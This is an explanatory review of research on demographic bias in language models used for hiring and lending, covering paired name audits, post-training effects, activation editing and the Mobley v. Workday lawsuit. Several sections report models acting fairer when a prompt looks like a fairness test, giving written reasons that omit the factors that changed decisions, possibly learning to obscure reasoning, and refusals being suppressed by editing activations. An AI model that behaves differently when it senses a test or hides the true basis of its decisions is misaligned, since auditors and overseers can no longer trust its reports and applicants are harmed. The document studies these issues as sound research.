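Researchers wrote 4,800 questions, each asking a model to choose one of ten groups as, for example, the most likely "promotable employee" or "healthcare scammer". The questions covered 16 characteristics, including race, religion and body type. More than 82% of the time, Llama-2-13B did not pick a group. The researchers then altered the internal activity of ten open models to suppress refusals, and the models answered nearly every question.

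Llama-3.1-8B chose "Black" as the group most likely to reoffend in about 56% of cases, when an even split between ten groups would give 10%. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen disproportionately linked Muslims with terrorism. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently fairer.

The method could have created these preferences instead of revealing them, so the researchers ran a standard bias test on one model with and without the alteration. Most scores barely changed. They also found that, even before they suppressed the refusals, the model's internal activity differed between the answers it would later favour and those it would not.

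The answers are hard to interpret. People who use the ordinary model never see them. When a model is forced to choose among ten groups, a slight preference will look like a strong one if the model always picks the most likely answer. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that the hidden preferences could affect everyday conversations, but they didn't test this. Their results are better evidence that refusals shouldn't count as fairness than that users are harmed.

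### Whether associations predict decisions

All of these tests are open to the same doubt, because a link between a dialect and the word "lazy" does harm only when it affects how a system treats someone. Thaler and colleagues note that measures of bias inside a model often correlate poorly with its behaviour in practical tasks. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which reports the results of an association test on 24 models, cautions against treating the scores as unconscious attitudes rather than links between words.

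Törnberg also ran an experiment with names, in which the models' stereotypes were a misleading guide to their hiring ratings. Of the 19 models, 18 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with white names, yet all 19 rated them as more hireable, by an average of 3 points. He suspects that developers have corrected the hiring bias that auditors look for most often, but not the stereotype.

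Dialect that implies a user's race can work in the user's favour. Two models refused almost none of the instructions that Haq and Saldías wrote in African American English, but they refused more often when the user said in standard English that he was Black.

With dialect, though, Törnberg found that ratings of traits and hireability fell together, and Hofmann and colleagues found bias in the same direction across adjectives, jobs and verdicts. An association test therefore seems more informative when developers haven't specifically trained the model's decisions to differ from its associations.

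In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the person involved or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, choices that harmed the person rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, even though the models nearly always solved them. The researchers conclude that models behave fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test.

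But the average result worsened for men and white people as well as for women and minorities, and three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the other direction. Solving a puzzle might make a model's choices harsher whoever is involved. Testing the models with a puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the person's favourite colour, would show whether that is the reason.

None of these experiments resembles a real job application, which also includes qualifications and work history. That information might outweigh dialect, or dialect might still decide between otherwise similar candidates. Many speakers of African American English also switch to standard English when they apply for a job, so this kind of bias is more likely to affect them through interview transcripts, chat messages or social-media posts. The most useful test would give a model complete applications with identical qualifications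 and change only the dialect of the interview answers.

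## Language models that screen résumés and do not state their reasons

Tests that change the name on a job application are closer to real hiring than tests with tweets, because the model has a work history and education to judge. The results can also be compared with those for human recruiters, whom Kline and colleagues tested in the same way.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues had models judge applicants for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies in the United States. They invented four pairs of applicants for each vacancy, or 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero so that the model always gave its most likely answer,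 and switched off written reasoning in the models that use it.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs. In the other 1,396, it approved only the applicant with the white name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times. The model's racial gap is the difference between these counts, 510 pairs, or 2.12% of all pairs.

To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers. If names made no difference, each of the other pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

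χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Here it is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so names clearly affected this model's answers.

A small audit could easily have missed this bias. With the same bias, 500 pairs would produce, on average, about 20 decisions in favour of the white name and 9 in favour of the Black name. The statistic would be 10² ÷ 29, or 3.4, which is not significant. An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and about 8,000 to have the same chance of detecting the 0.61-point gap in the later GPT-4o-mini.

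Some of the results were:

| Model | Release | Applicants approved | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
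| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The approval rates in the third column are for the race test, and some differ in the test for sex. Of the thirteen models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps were small enough that they might be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

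Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which approved roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo has a ratio of about 0.98 because it approved 91% of applicants. At that rate it is hardly screening them, and its gap might be quite different if it had to pick one in ten.

The study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a historical trend. But if discrimination in past hiring and in web text fixed the direction of a model's bias, at least some of the thirteen later models should have favoured white names. Those models may have learned to favour white names before something overrode that pattern. Either way, an applicant who loses an interview because of a white name has been treated unequally.

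### Whether post-training caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, so later post-training would have to differ in its examples or aims to explain it. The newer models also differ in their pretraining text and size.

A better test, which Bone and colleagues also used, compares a model before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this for ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, using applicant profiles that explicitly stated sex, race and disability. By their figures, the base models selected women about 2.6% more often than otherwise identical men, and the post-trained models about 13.5% more often. The advantage for Black applicants over white ones rose from about 2% to 10%. The base models selected disabled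 applicants about 3% less often than other applicants, and the post-trained models about 8% less often.

Wang and colleagues describe this as amplification, with increases of 396% for women, 413% for Black applicants and 152% for the disability penalty. But the base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications, and post-training also raised the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, sex and race became only somewhat more important, and disability became less important. The absolute gaps still matter to applicants, but the percentages exaggerate how much post-training increased the models' sensitivity to identity in particular.

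These results support part of the hypothesis. Post-training pushed decisions towards women and Black applicants, but on average the base models had no bias in favour of white applicants to reverse. Bone and colleagues, who used names to indicate race instead of stating it, did find two base models with such a bias, which post-training almost removed. Nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors, so the cause of the reversal in OpenAI's models remains unproved.

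*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) provides some evidence about which stage of post-training matters. It examined which sex models assign to a person when the prompt doesn't give one. Training on examples of good answers multiplied the odds of a female persona by 2.31 compared with the base model. This multiple rose to 2.77 after further training on preferred answers, and to 3.14 after training with rewards for checkable answers. If 30% of the base model's personas were female, for example, the shares after these stages would be 50%, 54% and 57%. The ranking of occupations changed less, and jobs that the base model associated with men still had fewer female personas than other jobs.

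The examples used in post-training may also explain why disabled applicants did not benefit. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to post-train Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. Examples that defended the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This is a correlation in one model family. Retraining the model with the missing examples added would be a proper test.

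The models penalized disabled applicants less than human employers have. In earlier experiments, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, while the post-trained models gave them 6% fewer overall. An employer that replaced a typical recruiter with one of these models might therefore discriminate less against disabled people, but all employers using such models could share the remaining bias.

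### Why audits reach different answers

Other audits from 2026 have found bias in favour of men, bias against ethnic minorities, or no bias at all. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers gave the models different tasks.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from 2,484 anonymised résumés. They gave each résumé twelve identities, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between 1% and 2.8%. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to call.

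The two results for GPT-4o-mini are compatible, because the male and female résumés in the salary study differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The male version might describe a "technical" professional and the female version an "understanding" one. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the names and the descriptions separately. For GPT-4o-mini, male names and pronouns had no significant effect on the estimate, while the descriptions associated with men raised it by about 1%. The descriptions therefore probably caused most of this model's gap.

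This doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek. When the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, a male name and pronouns alone raised its salary estimate by about 1.5%, although Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model approved women more often. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. One possible explanation is that a salary question leads a model to predict what such a person earns, and women earn less on average, while a hiring question is closer to what developers cover in post-training. Whatever the cause, an employer that audits only the shortlist could miss a pay gap.

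*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that the preference for women seen with American résumés also appeared in five models given Japanese résumés and instructions in Japanese. In Singapore, however, results for ethnic minorities were the opposite of those in most American tests. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues took 100 résumés without names and added languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteering typical of different groups. Across 18 models, the versions suggesting Chinese or white applicants did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants did worst.

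Deleting names would not have prevented this, because one model identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the added details, mainly the languages. Some of the details might be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club, which suggests technical interest. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the languages, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested, even though none of the jobs required a particular language. Developers may have focused on the groups that American audits usually cover, but the study could not test this.

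The wording of the job advert can also affect the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports tests of six small models. Adverts that used words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered women's scores, while adverts that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. The test for race is easier to interpret because both versions of an advert had the same job title. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of applicants who were not white. These profiles named the applicant's group, and the researchers found that this label was the main cause of the effect, so the result may not apply to ordinary applications.

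An audit's design can also affect its results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants one at a time, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four together. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 demographic gaps was statistically significant. In the rankings, candidates gained about as much from being listed first as from any demographic trait.

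When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal. They also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not by themselves show that the models were hiding a preference. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received and asked about its purpose. The models described the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and they still found no significant gap in the rankings.

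This is encouraging evidence about newer models, but it doesn't refute the name test of Gao and colleagues. One of the later study's five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in that test. The later study averaged that model's results with those of the other four, which could hide a gap of that size, and used only twelve basic profiles for hiring.

### Finding a reason that the model leaves out

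Gao and colleagues allowed the models to answer with only one word, so there was no explanation to check. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which should in principle let a recruiter spot an improper reason. But the model generates this text too, and the text may leave out factors that affected the decision.

An unstated bias is a factor that changes a model's decisions but seldom appears among its stated reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for such factors that doesn't need a list of suspected biases. They tried it on hiring, loans and university admissions.

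The search first sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity. A language model reads three from each group and suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. It then edits applications to make each factor more or less prominent, and another model discards factors whose edits also change too much else in the application. This check removed 42% of the suggested factors.

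The model under test then decides on both versions of each application, and the software applies McNemar's test to the pairs where the decisions differ. Because the search tries many factors, it requires stronger evidence for each. With 50 factors, for example, the usual 5% significance threshold would drop to 0.1% (5% ÷ 50). The software starts with a small sample and enlarges it in stages, dropping factors that are unlikely to reach significance.

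Finally, another language model reads the reasoning given for the flipped decisions. A factor counts as unstated if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of those cases. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it, but calling it irrelevant to the decision does.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other.

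A reviewer who read a few dozen of these flipped decisions would probably have noticed religion in some of them. But nobody can identify the flipped decisions without running the paired test, and an employer or bank normally sees only one version of each application.

In hiring, the search found unstated sex bias in five of the seven models and unstated racial bias in five. Across all three tasks, every unstated sex or racial bias favoured women or ethnic minorities. The search also found preferences that a standard audit would probably not have covered. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the advert didn't ask for it.

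Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated biases, partly because its responses mentioned race and sex more openly. One racial factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. This openness makes the model's reasoning easier to monitor, but it does little to help an applicant when race is one of the stated reasons.

To test the search, the researchers told a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. Because the researchers had planted these biases, the 85% figure doesn't show what share of natural biases the search would find.

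The method can't find a factor that the first language model never suggests. Small effects can fail the strict significance test, and different runs on the same model found somewhat different factors. The 30% limit also excludes a factor that appears in the reasoning for 40% of flipped decisions, even though it is missing from the reasoning for the other 60%. Arcuschin and colleagues found that most factors were far from the limit, so its exact value mattered little.

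A significant result also doesn't show that a factor is improper. A law firm might have good reason to care about formal writing, even if a bank doesn't. Changing a name or a hobby can suggest social class as well as race, so someone has to examine the edited applications before calling the result discrimination.

### How realistic details brought out hidden gaps

Arcuschin and colleagues used résumés from an earlier study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which had found larger gaps. That study first ran a simple test of the kind common in earlier audits, giving the models a résumé, a name and an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in this test.

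The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. When the details came from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from about 2 points to 11. All the racial gaps favoured Black applicants, and the sex gaps favoured women.

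Meta's text praised diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour these groups. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted that praise, the gaps stayed about as large. Nobody knows which detail caused them. Asking the models to write out their reasoning removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants.

In 63 résumé reviews where changing the applicant's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model never cited either as a factor in its written reasoning. The true rate of such acknowledgment is therefore unlikely to be much above 5%.

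The models also showed bias when the researchers replaced names with membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. University names also suggest prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

### Editing the model's internal representation

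Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the model's internal activity while it processed an application. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these activations. Moving an activation along the direction for race makes it more like those the model produces for one racial group and less like those for another.

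The researchers first ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for race, adjusted it so that activations that always vary a lot wouldn't dominate, and scaled it to a length of 1. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

Next they measured how far each group's average lies along the direction and took the midpoint as a neutral value. While the model reads a résumé, the software moves every activation to that midpoint:

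v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, m is the neutral value, and v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Multiplying the matching numbers in the lists v and u and adding the results gives v·u.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an activation has only two numbers, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the two groups' averages lie at 8 and 4, so the neutral value is 6. An applicant whose activation is (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. This is one unit too high, so the software subtracts (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (4.4, 4.2) and puts the applicant at 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 6. The software moves every other applicant to 6 too, so this component no longer distinguishes applicants by race. The rest of the activation, including whatever it encodes about experience and skills, stays the same.

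The software made this edit for both race and sex, in every layer and for every fragment of text. In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap associated with university names, even though the direction came from scenarios that never used those names. This makes it more likely that the models had responded to race and not only to the universities' prestige.

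The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In situations where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed their average approval rate by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the component to zero stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help. It also works only on traits chosen in advance. Karvonen and Marks tested two racial groups and two sexes, but not disability or age, although post-training can make models less favourable to older applicants. Removing one direction may also leave information about the trait elsewhere in the activation. The small remaining gaps suggest this was a minor problem here, but it could be larger on a different task.

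### Whether reasoning makes decisions fairer

Written reasoning can reduce a model's biases even when it is a poor guide to them, because a model that works through the qualifications may depend less on a first association. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring gaps of about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks had reported for similar material. Arcuschin and colleagues think written reasoning may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and edits.

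*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* tested this more directly. The models had to match words with groups, for instance "career" and "family" words with a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means every match followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
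| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The results for Claude are the most persuasive, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two models that also differed in other ways. Reasoning doesn't seem to weaken word associations in general, because it did not reduce associations with neutral words that often appear in good or bad contexts, such as "cause", which people use more often about damage than about happiness. The models may instead have used the extra steps to recognise a stereotype that post-training had taught them to avoid.

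Telling smaller open models to think step by step has had mixed results. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". On one set of questions, the instruction raised Llama3-8B's share of correct answers from 43% to 76%. On another, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's share from 78% to 69%.

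Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. The classifiers usually worked well with or without reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the bias remained inside the model. That is possible, but a model's activity should predict its answer whether or not the answer is biased. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than the result of an experiment that changes the activity and measures the effect on decisions.

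In hiring, asking a model for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. When Tan and colleagues required a short explanation before each verdict, the average difference between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall change could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran found that a small positive effect on the ratings of Black applicants shrank with reasoning on, but they tested this on only two models.

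Training a model to write more acceptable reasons could also make monitoring harder. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to obscure their real reasoning, so penalizing a model for the reasons it writes may remove an improper reason from the text but not from the decision.

### What a paired test can find before launch

Finding GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap takes 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 short requests, which OpenAI or one of its customers could have sent before using the model on any applicant. Since a paired test needs no access to a model's weights or reasons, opacity doesn't explain why a bias of this kind would go unnoticed until after wide use. But a test that is too small or too artificial can give false reassurance. Gao and colleagues note that in 2023 Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or sex in a few models, using résumés that also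 differed in education and experience.

The results from Karvonen and Marks are a reason to test the exact prompt the employer will use, including its company description and its instructions on how many people to accept. A result for yes-or-no answers may not apply to rankings or salary estimates. The employer would also need to repeat the test when it changes the prompt or the developer updates the model.

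Even a large test can give a wrong result if the groups don't receive the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran at first thought that rewording their prompt had produced a gap of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part of the test had appeared on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01. To find out how small a bias their method could detect, they also planted disparities of known size in a set of rankings. The method reliably recovered the large ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

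A model can infer who someone is from more than their name, so an audit that changes only names would miss a bias triggered by dialect, languages or hobbies. The automatic search can suggest more factors to test, but testing every combination would quickly become impractical.

A paired test also can't detect a difference in outcomes that comes from the applicants' real histories. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps because they looked after children. Changing the names on the résumés would reveal no bias, because the model rejects men and women with such a gap alike. Yet it would reject more women, and the employer might have to justify the rule. The US health-care score would also have passed a paired test, because it didn't use race as an input and changing a patient's race on the record would not have changed the score.

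## Mobley v. Workday: how rejected applicants try to prove a pattern

Rejected applicants usually have neither the access to the system needed for a paired test nor the records of many applicants needed to compare outcomes. They know what they submitted and that they were rejected, but not whether software scored their application, which criteria counted or who else applied.

Even a long run of rejections is hard to interpret. Someone with a 2% chance of an interview each time has a 13% chance of getting none from 100 applications (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With a 5% chance each time, the probability of getting none is about 0.6%. To judge whether 100 rejections are suspicious, applicants need to know the normal interview rate for people like them, and they seldom do.

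In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are trying to prove discrimination from this position. According to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the case is the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software.

### More than 100 rejections

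Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him although he met the requirements.

Judge Rita Lin described two of these applications in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). While working on contract for Hewlett Packard, Mobley applied for a job there with requirements that allegedly matched his existing role. The company rejected him the next month. He applied to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

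Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Employers could infer his race and age from his résumé, which lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation date of 1995. On disability, he argues that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on the assessments or personality tests that many of the employers required.

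He also alleges that the tools learn from employers' existing staff and reproduce their biases. He says in his complaint that the tools integrate pymetrics. Pymetrics' models learned from current employees and had an adverse impact on Black applicants for some positions. That makes the allegation more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a model scored Mobley.

The rejection from Unum suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show that AI made the decision. The employer could have set a simple rule for the software to apply, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence. An applicant can't tell whether AI or a simple rule was used, but Workday's liability may depend on which it was.

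### The rulings so far

Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too little detail about Workday's role and the practice that had caused the harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. At this stage of a US lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim.

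Workday argued that federal discrimination law didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. But the law applies to employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Otherwise, employers could escape liability by outsourcing the decision. But she said that a company would not be liable as an agent if its software, like a spreadsheet, only applied criteria chosen by the employer.

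Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the disparate-impact claims, which do not require intent, go ahead, relying on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and on his allegation that the tools used biased training data.

In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

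Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that a notice could therefore invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The standard for a provisional ruling is low, and its only direct effect is to let the plaintiffs notify others. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a product of a company Workday bought in 2024, and ordered Workday to list the customers that switched on its AI features, HR Dive reported.

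By 2026 the case had three more named plaintiffs and included claims of sex discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to go ahead. Workday had argued that the law didn't protect people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin found it enough that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability need not depend on each employer's.

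In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The age claim could still fail, whatever the data show, if job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. The court refused Workday an immediate appeal on that question in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that only existing employees can bring such claims.

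### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

Plaintiffs must first identify a specific practice. A complaint that employers reject older people is too vague, but a particular screening tool may be specific enough. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for example, extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

Next, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and a causal link between it and the practice. Suppose the tool rates 450 of 1,000 younger applicants as good or strong, but only 300 of 1,000 older applicants for the same jobs. The older group's rate is two-thirds of the younger group's. That is a disparity in ratings, but if recruiters ignore the ratings, it has no effect on who gets an interview. One way to estimate the tool's effect is to compare employers that use it with employers that don't:

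effect = (older rate − younger rate, with the tool) − (older rate − younger rate, without it)

If employers that use the tool interview 6% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones, while other employers interview 8% and 10%, the age gap is 4 percentage points with the tool and 2 without it. The tool then lowers older applicants' interview rate by 2 points, provided that the two groups of employers and their applicants are otherwise alike.

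If the plaintiffs get this far in a race or sex case, the defendant can still argue that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The plaintiffs can then propose a less harmful alternative, such as a version of the tool that ignores employment gaps but picks equally capable staff.

Age claims are easier to defend against. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), the US Supreme Court held that an employer only needs to have relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to show that it had no less discriminatory option.

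According to the certification order, people who want a court to stop the practice need only show that it denied them the chance to compete on equal terms and that they intend to apply again. Not every member of the collective has to have been qualified, let alone the best candidate. Qualifications could matter more when the court decides who should receive money.

### What the plaintiffs can make Workday disclose

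To calculate these rates, the plaintiffs need each applicant's score, outcome and demographic group, as well as the employer's settings. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand evidence from the other, a court can order a company to hand over relevant, unprivileged material that it holds or controls.

On 29 May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused two of the plaintiffs' most important requests, Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. One was for Workday's own bias tests. Beeler found that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the testing was legal advice. She also ruled that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

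A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias but withhold the results from the people who sue it. Supporters of privilege argue that companies might not look for problems if their findings could be used against them. Still, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests, and if many do, outsiders will see fewer results.

The plaintiffs also requested the applicant records of Workday's customers. Under Workday's standard contract, each customer owns its data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The contract lets Workday release the data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday control of the records, since it had no right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs can demand the records directly from employers, but some employers have told them to ask Workday.

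Beeler ordered Workday to produce diversity reports about its own workforce because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire. The reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but the standard federal form counts employees by job category, race and sex, not by age.

Applicants' ages are difficult to measure. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation dates or work history as proxies, but some plaintiffs had left signs of their age off their applications, as older people have reason to do. An analysis based on graduation dates would miss many such applicants, who may have fared differently from those who gave a date.

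Applicants also had to know which employers to name. In a tentative ruling in August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) proposed that people joining the case type in employers' names, because publishing Workday's customer list might harm its business.

### Workday's answer and the motion to split up the case

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to decertify it, which would leave each member to pursue a separate claim. In a second filing, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. A class includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, and Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI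 Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings.

Workday denies discriminating and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that customers choose and configure the AI features they use. Earlier in the case, it said its software did not recommend applicants, screen them out or predict their success. Lin did not accept this description in 2025, partly because Workday's website advertised AI-driven recommendations. After her ruling, a Workday spokesperson said the ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence" and that the case was without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Workday Hit With Lawsuit Claiming Its AI Shuts Out Black, Disabled*.

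Workday also disputes that the challenged features form a single system. The plaintiffs challenge three: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two companies built them and trained them on different data.

Pooled figures can mislead here, as they did for pymetrics. Suppose half of the employers interview only people with high ratings, and advance 5% of older and 10% of younger applicants. The other half ignore the ratings and advance 10% of both groups. If each half has the same number of applicants from each age group, the combined rates are 7.5% and 10%, a ratio of 0.75. That ratio understates the harm at the first half and suggests harm at the second, where there is none.

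In 2025 Lin wrote that such variation did not prevent a collective case if statistics could show a net effect from one common policy. This reasoning answers the objection about employers' settings better than the objection about separate products. If the features share neither data nor design, evidence about one is of little use in judging the others, and a separate group for each feature would make more sense.

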